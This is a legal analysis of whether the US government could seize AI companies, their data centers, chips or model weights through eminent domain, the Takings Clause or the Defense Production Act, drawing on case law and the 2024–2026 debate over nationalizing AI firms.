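# Eminent domain and the Takings Clause as a route to seizing US AI companies, computing power or model weights

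## What eminent domain is and how it entered the debate over AI companies

Eminent domain is the power of a government to take private property for public use without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay the owner just compensation, usually the property's fair market value at the time of the taking. Governments use the power mostly to get land for roads, pipelines, power lines and public buildings. Since 2024, and much more since early 2026, politicians and commentators have discussed whether the federal government should take over the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Eminent domain is relevant because it might let the government take an AI company, or its models, against the owners' will if it paid for them.

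The Fifth Amendment ends with the Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." A government exercises eminent domain through a legal proceeding called condemnation, and a taking has to pass four tests.

A taking must meet four requirements. First, whoever orders it needs legal authority. *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* (2025), by the Columbia law professor Thomas Merrill, explains that the power belongs to the legislature, and that a president, an agency or a utility company can condemn property only if a statute clearly gives them that power. Second, the thing taken must be private property. This is usually land, which was the subject of 304 of the 308 published appellate decisions that Merrill surveyed in the 1980s, but the Supreme Court has also applied the clause to steamboats and trade secrets. Third, the taking must be for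 a public use, and fourth, the government must pay just compensation. For an AI company, public use is probably the easiest of the four to satisfy, although it has caused the most public anger.

### Public use after Kelo

That anger goes back to *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, Connecticut, wanted a private developer to rebuild a neighborhood near a new Pfizer plant, and it condemned the homes of Susette Kelo and several neighbors who refused to sell. The owners argued that transferring property from one private party to another in the hope of economic growth was not a public use. The Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four, but the developer never built the project.

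The Court was building on two earlier cases. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954) it let the District of Columbia take a department store while clearing a "blighted" area, regardless of the store's own condition. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) it let Hawaii take land from large landlords and sell it to their tenants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in *Midkiff* that the Court had never struck down a compensated taking that was "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose". Under that test the government does not have to prove that its plan will work or that it tried something milder first.

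A federal taking of an AI company for defense or safety would very probably satisfy the public use requirement. Congress would need only a rational link between the taking and an aim such as securing a military capability or keeping a dangerous model away from a foreign government. The case would also be easier than *Kelo*, because the government would keep the property and use it. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in *Kelo*, wanted to limit eminent domain to property that the government owns or the public physically uses, and an AI laboratory under federal ownership would meet even that standard. It would be harder to defend taking one company's data centers and giving them to a competitor. *Kelo* would probably allow that transfer too, given a plausible defense reason, but *Kelo*'s critics want judges to stop such transfers.

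One of those critics is Richard Epstein of New York University, who, like Merrill, wrote for a *Yale Journal on Regulation* symposium on the decision's twentieth anniversary. Epstein points out in *Kelo at the Crossroads of Constitutional and Administrative Law* that the word "conceivable" appears nowhere in the Fifth Amendment. Older courts approved takings on behalf of private companies mainly where a landowner could hold out. A railroad has to follow a direct route and a mine cannot move, so one owner in the way could demand far more than the land was worth. Epstein wants judges to return to roughly that limit. He builds on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. He sees no good reason for judges to trust officials more on public use than on statutes, and he proposes intermediate scrutiny,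 which requires a substantial justification instead of a merely conceivable one.

Epstein calls it highly uncertain that the courts will adopt his view, and the Supreme Court recently declined to hear *Bowers Development*, a case that would have let it reconsider the question. Even if the courts adopted his view in full, it would do little for the owners of an AI company facing a federal takeover, because he accepts government takings for the public's own use. It would help them if the government planned to transfer the property to a rival.

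Merrill, by contrast, reads the clause as containing no ban on takings for private purposes. The drafters could have written that private property shall not be taken except for public use, but they did not. In his view, the phrase "taken for public use" identifies the takings for which the government must pay, which are those where it forces the transfer of a particular asset to use as an input to a publicly authorized project. Merrill adds that states in the founding era used eminent domain for mills and private roads without objection. In his account, the remaining restraints on the government are the need for legislative authority, the duty to pay, and voters.

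Merrill's theory matters for AI because of what it implies about when the government must pay. He compares two wartime cases. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the Union army had taken steamboats and used them to carry its goods, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner money. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the army had destroyed oil facilities only to keep them from advancing Japanese troops, and the Court held that the government owed nothing.

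The same distinction could apply to a seizure of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. If the Pentagon took the weights to run the model, the case would resemble *Russell*. If officials ordered a company to delete a model because they judged it too dangerous to exist, the case would be closer to *Caltex* and to the cases that let governments destroy spoiled food without paying for it. A safety rationale could therefore help the government both to show public use and to argue that it owes no compensation, but only if it actually destroyed the model or shut it down. This extrapolates from Merrill's theory, which is itself a proposal. The Supreme Court currently works from a long list of historical exceptions to the duty to pay, which Merrill wants to replace with a single principle.

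### Open takings and owners' claims

All of this assumes an open taking, in which the government sets out to acquire property and pay for it. In the simplest version for a company, which Porcaro (2026) describes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, the government seizes all of the common stock, pays the shareholders the market price and then controls the firm. Nobody disputes that a taking has occurred, but the owners can still contest the government's authority and the price.

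In other cases, the owner sues, arguing that a rule or other government action that hurt them took their property, and the government denies that it took anything. Some of these claims concern a regulatory taking, a rule that restricts property so severely that courts treat it as a taking even though the owner keeps title. Merrill sees this doctrine, which dates from *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), as a way to stop governments from using regulation to obtain the use of property without paying for it.

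AI companies already bring such claims. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, xAI argued that the information is a trade secret and that forced disclosure amounts to an uncompensated taking. California was not trying to acquire anything from xAI, so the company first has to persuade a court that there was a taking. Owners would face the same burden if Washington tightened its control over AI companies through regulation without formally taking them over.

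### The debate over nationalizing AI companies

That gradual route was one of two futures people were already arguing about in 2024. In a long memo that year, *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He compared such a program to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and expected the federal government to commit fully to it.

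Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, replied in August 2024 that it was wrong to expect nationalization, the transfer of a private company or control of it to the national government. They thought the US government would add controls step by step as its security concerns grew, and they sketched thirteen groups of measures, from reporting duties and cybersecurity rules to government shareholdings. They called this process "soft nationalization" and treated total nationalization as a last resort. They noted that American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and they thought the companies were too big to take over. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around AI, and Cheng and Katzke saw no feasible way for the government to take full ownership of the chipmaker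 Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion.

The argument from size applies less to OpenAI or Anthropic, which the government could take without also taking a search engine or an advertising business. The forecast also depends on how frightened officials are. A government that believed it was about to lose control of a superintelligent system would not be deterred by the legal costs that normally deter it.

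On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that mentions nationalization, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and those who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would also draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill would not give anyone the power to take a company, and it was still a proposal in February 2026.

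In April 2026, *The Atlantic* published a report on how a government takeover of AI companies might work. The Pentagon had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, against Anthropic. The magazine interviewed about twelve people, including legal scholars, AI policy specialists and former Pentagon and Trump administration officials. According to a summary by the news site Claw Times, the scenarios ranged from full seizure to utility-style regulation. The report is good evidence that informed people now take the possibility of a takeover seriously, though not that anyone is planning one.

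The national security argument for state control has a general form and a sharper one. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) relies on a federal commission's warning from 2021 that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. But a race with China is as good a reason for public investment as for public ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, is more specific. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and a military that depends on a model will not readily accept a supplier's veto over lawful operations. The article names four possible triggers for tighter control:

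- a model with dangerous abilities in, for example, hacking or biology
- a major training run that the government learns of too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Even so, its forecast is close to Cheng and Katzke's. It predicts reporting duties first, then conditions on release, then integration with defense work. It describes outright nationalization as "a crisis option", partly because a direct takeover would raise compensation and constitutional questions that nobody could settle quickly.

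Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and government equity stakes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that officials who own AI systems would have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical approaches go ahead and which applications are acceptable, and that innovation would suffer. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, raises a practical worry. In its invented scenario, government coercion drives out a few essential researchers, then investors, then customers, until the government controls a company that has fallen behind. Both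 arguments are for Congress to consider, since a judge applying *Kelo* would not decide whether a taking is wise.

Public ownership had gained support on both left and right by then. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for conditional nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. In November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) went further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, which would give the owners "$20 and bus fare". The Takings Clause is meant to prevent such a seizure by requiring the government to pay just compensation.

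Legal scholars wrote very little in 2024 and 2025 that discusses eminent domain over AI companies by name. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed the legal pathways to a national AI project as an open research question. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dismissed large nationalizations as "things of the past" and named the Defense Production Act as the government's main legal tool. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, dealt with limits on licensing models and classifying research. Frazier and Harrell (2025) discussed ownership on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, but they were discussing the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which came from a deal and not a seizure. Even in 2026, an article on eminent domain and AI could easily be about farmland. The University of Dayton (2026), for instance, describes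 power companies in Georgia and Pennsylvania turning to eminent domain for transmission lines to serve data centers.

The direct legal discussion began in June 2026, when the law professor Ilya Somin argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of large AI firms would violate the Takings Clause (Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*). In November, Porcaro considered a seizure that the government pays for. He correctly observes that the clause requires compensation but does not otherwise limit what the government can seize. However, the clause does not authorize seizures, so an official who wanted to take Anthropic would still need a statute that does.

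## Who can order a seizure, and how the Defense Production Act compares

Promising to pay for seized property does not make up for the lack of a statute authorizing the seizure. The main authority on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Harry Truman's takeover of the steel industry during the Korean War. After months of failed contract talks, the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because almost all weapons depended on steel. Sawyer left daily management largely unchanged, telling the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, and Truman's order allowed the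 companies to keep paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

The government argued that judges did not need to step in early, since the companies could recover full compensation later if the seizure proved unlawful. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, disagreed because earlier decisions had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything in the Court of Claims when officials took their property unlawfully. He added that the losses from the government running a working business would be hard or impossible to measure.

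An owner in that position therefore needs an injunction quickly. A district judge gave the steel companies one on April 30, three weeks after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended it the same day and the Supreme Court did not rule until June 2. A court can return a steel mill after eight weeks, but if government engineers had had access to a company's model weights for that long, they could have copied them, and a court order could not reliably undo the copying.

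### The limits on the president

Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Being commander in chief did not allow the president to take factories at home to settle a labor dispute, even with troops fighting in Korea. Congress could have authorized the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures in labor disputes.

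Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The other was section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* than on Black's opinion. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, that power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure in this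 last category because Congress had already set out how and when the government could seize property.

A president who seized an AI company without a statute would probably argue that Congress has never legislated on taking AI companies, which would put the case in the zone of twilight. The owners would answer that Congress has legislated on seizing industrial property in general and chose to keep only narrow powers. The owners have the better argument, though an emergency could weaken it. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no procedure for it. Government lawyers would rely on Clark's view if officials believed a model was about to cause a catastrophe.

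### What Congress has authorized

The general federal condemnation statutes cover only real estate. Section 3113 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023), allows an officer who already has authority to acquire real estate for a public use to do so by condemnation. In *United States v. Carmack* (1946), the Supreme Court likewise treated the law as a supplement to an existing power to obtain real estate.

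Section 3114 of the U.S. Code lets the government take title to land quickly. The government files a declaration of taking, which identifies the land, the public use and the legal authority, and deposits its own estimate of just compensation with the court. Title then passes immediately, and an appeal does not delay it. Under Section 3115, the head of the agency must first believe that the final award will probably fit within any price limit set by Congress. An agency with authority to acquire the site could use these sections to take a data center's land and building, but not stock or model weights.

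The surviving part of the 1948 act comes closer. It is now section 3816 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, and it works in stages:

1. The president places an order for "articles or materials" with a company that can produce them. Congress must have authorized their procurement exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program.
2. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the Armed Services committees must receive written notice, and 60 days of continuous session must pass without either house voting to disapprove.
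3. If the company refuses the order, fails to fill it on time or will not supply it at the set price, the president may take immediate possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" it has and operate it to produce the goods.
4. The government pays fair and just compensation, as rental for a seized facility or as the price of goods delivered.

The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house of Congress cannot veto executive action, so the disapproval vote is probably void, although the notice and the waiting period may survive. The wording of Section 3816 is a bigger obstacle to an AI seizure. It covers articles and materials but does not mention services, and AI companies mostly sell access to their models as a service. A model that a company sells to the public is also hard to describe as procured exclusively for the armed forces. If the government overcame both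 objections, it could occupy a company's data center and run a model there. The company would still own the building, the machines and the model, and a company that rents its computing power might have little worth occupying.

The *Industrial mobilization* provision in title 10 of the U.S. Code grants a similar power. It has no $25 million threshold and covers plants that can make "necessary supplies for the armed forces". It also provides for rent, but applies only in time of war or when war is imminent. An administration could argue that hostilities count as war without a formal declaration. It might cite military action against Iran, where lawmakers were negotiating in December 2026 over whether to stop funding offensive operations (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). A third statute, section 82 of title 50, covers factories equipped to build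 ships or war material for the Navy, according to the text on FindLaw.

None of these laws lets the government take a company's shares, and none clearly lets it take a copy of its weights. Export controls and emergency economic powers need no new act of Congress, but they mainly restrict what a company can do with its property. To take an AI company outright, Congress would have to pass a statute that settled at least the following:

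- which official can order the taking, and what that official must first find
- what the government takes, whether all the stock or specific assets such as weights, code, training data and chips
- when title passes, and how much the government must deposit beforehand
- which court sets the price, and which appropriation pays it
- who runs the company afterwards, and whether the government may license or sell its models to competitors

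Congress could borrow the deposit procedure from section 3114. It would need to take the most care in describing the property, because if the statute covered only equipment and facilities, the owners could argue that the model weights were neither.

### The titles of the Defense Production Act

Title II of the DPA, as enacted in 1950, gave the president a much broader power. He could requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities when national defense urgently required them and other ways of getting them on fair terms had been exhausted. Congress let Title II expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009 (Benjamin Press, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, 2026). The act now consists of Titles I, III and VII.

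Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its main powers to compel companies. The president can put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders, require a capable company to accept and perform a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government routinely uses the priority power. It used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, but has rarely used it since. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. Computing power might meet that test more easily than a model, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

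Title VII defines terms and lets the government gather information. President Biden used that power in an executive order, since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called even those reporting duties "overreach".

Title III of the DPA lets the government help companies expand production. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the tools as loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Since mid-2025 the Pentagon has also bought shares in companies, including 15 percent of the rare-earths miner MP Materials for $400 million and a $1 billion stake in L3Harris's missile business. The Pentagon has never clearly stated its legal basis for buying shares. Senator Jack Reed implied at a hearing that it had relied on the DPA, and pointed out that the act does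 not mention equity.

Press thinks the purchases are probably unlawful. The best argument for them is that section 303 lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for developing production capabilities. But the section requires presidential findings and notice to Congress, and spending above $50 million needs an act of Congress unless the president waives the requirement. The government has disclosed no notice or waiver. The White House also asked Congress to use the fiscal 2026 defense bill to clearly authorize equity purchases, and Congress did not. Congress would have had little need for much of Title II if Title III already allowed the government to acquire interests in private firms.

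The Pentagon has also cited its Industrial Base Fund, for which Congress appropriated more than $8 billion in 2025, partly for "investments". In December 2025 Congress listed the ways the department could spend that fund, and buying equity was not among them. A Senate defense bill would expressly authorize equity purchases and limit them. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported that the Senate version included an oversight board and mandatory briefings.

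These disputes concern sales the companies agreed to. Even on the Pentagon's broadest reading, Title III would let the government buy a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic only from a willing seller.

### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

The government came closest to compelling an AI company under Title I in February 2026. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On Tuesday, February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

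The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He concluded that its legality depended on what the government wanted, and he considered two possible demands.

The more likely demand was for Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, since the model and its weights would not change. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no one Claude without them. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored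 the government, though he agreed with the legal analyst Charlie Bullock that neither side had "a slam dunk".

The government could instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints. That demand would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has written that if Congress wanted the DPA to force companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. Courts are also skeptical when the executive claims vast powers under ambiguous statutes. The government could answer that the DPA's definition of services includes the development of critical technology.

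Rozenshtein compared forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general procedural law, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger statute. But Anthropic could have raised a First Amendment claim that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as protected expression.

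Because defying a DPA order can be a crime, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might have obtained within days. He also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court, since a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior. But Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead, so no court has decided whether Title I covers either demand.

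### An order for the weights

A government that wanted lasting control of a model would need its weights. It might use Title I of the Defense Production Act to order Anthropic to deliver a copy, and call the order an allocation. Title I's broad language about conditions would help support that reading, and the government could point out that the company would keep its own copy and go on selling access to everyone else.

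The order would still look more like a requisition than an allocation, in which the government decides who receives a company's goods or services. Anthropic sells the use of Claude, not the weights, so the government would be demanding the asset that produces the service. It would be like ordering a steelmaker to hand over a mill instead of its steel. Press's argument about Title II also applies here. In 1950 Congress wrote separate titles for allocating goods and for requisitioning property, and it later repealed the requisition title. A judge would therefore have reason to doubt that the president could use the allocation power to requisition property.

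If the government ordered Anthropic to run Claude on secure military computers but let the company keep control of the weights, the government would have a fair argument that it was allocating a service. It would have a stronger case for demanding a full copy of the weights from a company that already licensed them to other customers than from one that did not.

The company would very probably have a right to payment if the DPA authorized the order. A Title I order normally creates a contract with a price, and if the order didn't, the company could sue for a taking. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a paper mill's property by directing a power company's output to wartime uses, which cut off water the mill had a right to use. Customers who lost access to Claude because the military had priority would have a weaker claim.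 In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and the Court awarded nothing to a customer who lost a valuable contract as a result.

If a court found that the DPA did not authorize the order, the company would be in the same position as the steel companies in 1952, with a strong case for an injunction but a doubtful one for compensation. It would therefore do better to sue before delivering the weights.

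### The December 2026 expiry date

Most of the DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026. On September 2, President Trump signed a stopgap law that funded the government through December 11 and extended various other programs, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The August draft of those extensions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would have moved the DPA's expiry to December 11 as well.

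The obvious way to extend the act again would be another stopgap. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported talk of one lasting until February or March. On December 7 the two chambers still had no agreement, and Rosenberg reported that Senate leaders wanted a large package while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill. If the DPA lapsed, the president would lose its Title I and III powers. The plant-seizure statutes would remain in force because they have no expiry date.

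Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The bill would extend the DPA to September 2031, set rules for equity investments, and restrict the priority power in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The restriction would be modest, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves. But a president who wanted to use the power against an AI company would have to identify an emergency publicly.

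The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in March, according to the legislation tracker wtfvote.us (*DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). It then went onto the House calendar. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not finished by early December. In August, the Congressional Research Service found no Senate companion bill.

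| | Eminent domain | DPA Title I | DPA Title III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Needs a statute covering the property; the general condemnation statutes cover only land | In force to December 11, 2026; untested for model weights | Same expiry date; doubtful basis for buying shares |
| **What the government gets** | The property itself | Priority service, compelled contracts, allocated goods and services | More production, and possibly shares from a willing seller |
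| **Who keeps ownership** | The government becomes the owner | The company | Existing owners, except for any shares sold |
| **Payment** | Just compensation | Usually a contract price | Loans, subsidies or a negotiated purchase price |
| **Speed** | Immediate for land once the government files and deposits; a company would need a new law first | Potentially days, unless a court blocks the order | As long as negotiations and any approval by Congress take |

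## What could be taken: shares, data centers and model weights

If a statute authorized it, the government could take an AI company's stock, the data centers and chips it uses, or its model weights. These often have different owners, and courts have far more experience with takings of land and goods than with takings of information.

### Company stock

Stock is intangible personal property that belongs to the shareholders. A government that took all of a company's stock, including any special shares with the right to choose directors, would control the company, which would still own its weights, code and equipment. The company would not have to transfer any trade secrets, so the government would avoid most of the legal doubts about taking weights separately.

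The government would also acquire a company with large debts and commitments. According to jhallard, the leading labs have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, assuming they could keep raising money. The government would have to fund those contracts or let the company default.

### Data centers and chips

Chips, unlike land and buildings, are personal property, and the Supreme Court held in a case about raisins that the Takings Clause applies when the government physically seizes such property. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that the federal government, to support prices, required growers to hand over a share of their crop, which it sold or gave away, returning any profit to the growers. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins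 plus a penalty. An appeals court initially upheld the program, partly because it thought the Takings Clause protected personal property less than land.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land (SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015)). The judgment was 5–4, but Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Agricultural Program a Taking* (2015) reports that only Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed that this was a physical taking. The growers' right to leftover profits did not change the result. By the same reasoning, seizing a company's chips would be a taking even if the government promised the owner a share of the income.

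Many AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers or data center developers. Taking such a company's stock would give the government the company's rental contracts but not the machines. If the government took the machines instead, it would owe their owner compensation, and the AI company's claim would depend on its contract. A tenant with a lease on a particular building has a property interest in that lease. A customer that buys computing time as a service might get nothing, like the steel customer in *Omnia*.

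### Why weights are probably trade secrets

Model weights are files that someone can copy without removing the originals. They usually belong to the developer, even when they are stored on another firm's machines. If the government seized a rented data center and used the weights stored there, it would be using property from two owners.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that trade secret law is probably the only kind of intellectual property law that protects weights. Copyright requires a human author, and weights come out of a mathematical training process. A company can patent a specific invention but not an abstract idea, and AI progress comes mostly from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which rarely amount to a patentable invention. Trade secret law covers all of these, but only while they stay secret,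 so a developer that publishes its weights has no trade secret in them for the government to take.

Courts have not settled whether the Takings Clause protects patents. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents. In *Oil States* (2018), the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" but warned against reading its decision to mean that they are not property under the Takings Clause. The question has limited practical importance because a statute lets patent owners sue the government for compensation. That statute does not cover trade secrets, so an AI company would need to rely on the Constitution if the government took weights it held as trade secrets.

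### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data and guarded it closely. Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data when it evaluated a competitor's application, and to publish some of it. Monsanto sued, arguing that both practices took its property.

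The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. A company can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, much as it can with physical property. Whether the EPA's use or disclosure of the data was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted it:

- **Before October 22, 1972:** The pesticide law neither promised secrecy nor authorized disclosure. Monsanto could not reasonably have counted on secrecy, so there was no taking.
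- **From October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978:** The law barred the EPA from publishing trade secrets or using them to evaluate competitors' applications. If the EPA now did either, it could be a taking.
- **After September 30, 1978:** The law warned companies that the EPA could use and publish their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell its product, had no claim.

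The Court still refused to block the EPA from using the 1972–1978 data. A competitor that relied on Monsanto's data had to offer payment, and if the two companies could not agree, either could demand binding arbitration. If the award fell short of just compensation, Monsanto could sue the United States for the rest. Arbitration did not cover publication of the data, but Monsanto could sue over that too.

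Congress might try to apply the post-1978 rule to AI companies by requiring them to hand over a copy of their weights as a condition of selling future models. *Horne* would be an obstacle because it held that the government could not make growers give up some of their raisins as a condition of selling the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. Government lawyers would argue that a model that can help hackers is more like a pesticide. The company could answer that Monsanto had submitted test data about its product, whereas weights are the product itself. I expect the condition would be easier to defend for future models than for models a company had already trained without warning.

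In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts disclosure law before handing over their secrets. The law required them to list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount, and the state could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. The companies had tried and failed to reverse-engineer one another's products, and published lists would have made this much easier. The First Circuit struck down the requirement by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test to apply.

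The judges could have applied either of two tests. Under the total-loss rule from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation is automatically a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of land. Under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic impact, the interference with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Judge Juan Torruella declined to apply *Lucas* to trade secrets and found a taking under *Penn Central*. In Musser's account of the split, Judge Bruce Selya thought publication would wipe out the property right completely.

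### Three ways to take the same weights

If the government wanted the weights of a company's best model, the clearest taking would be to seize every copy. The government would then have the model, and the company could no longer run or sell it. A court would hardly need the total-loss rule or *Penn Central*, since both apply to regulations that fall short of outright acquisition.

The government could instead publish the weights. The company could still run the model, but so could anyone else with enough computing power. Publication would probably be a taking too. In *Monsanto*, the Court thought it irrelevant that the data would remain useful to Monsanto after disclosure, because the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. Under Selya's approach, publication would be a total loss. Under *Penn Central*, the company's loss of exclusive control over a valuable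 asset, probably without warning, would favor finding a taking, though a strong public purpose could help the government.

There is still some doubt about which test would apply. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that publishing a trade secret destroys it without transferring it to anyone, so the rules on outright appropriation fit awkwardly. A company would therefore be wise to argue both tests.

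The most doubtful case is a secret copy that the government uses while the company keeps selling access to the model. A recent decision about the baseball player Roberto Clemente would help the government. Puerto Rico had put his likeness on license plates, and his family argued that this was automatically a taking of their trademark. The First Circuit disagreed in January 2026, according to inversecondemnation's *Government's Use of Roberto Clemente Trademark Isn't a Categorical Physical Invasion Taking* (2026). The court reasoned that even a small physical invasion displaces the owner from that space, while using a trademark does not necessarily displace its owner. It left open the possibility that trademark infringement could be a taking under a different test. On November 9, the Supreme Court declined to hear the family's appeal, according to its docket for *Clemente Properties, Inc.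 v. Pierluisi-Urrutia* (2026).

The government could also argue that it does not compete with the company, so a copy of the weights that it keeps secret would not reduce the company's commercial advantage. Texas, for example, required tobacco companies to submit the same kind of ingredient lists as Massachusetts did but barred publication of trade secrets, and the companies complied without suing.

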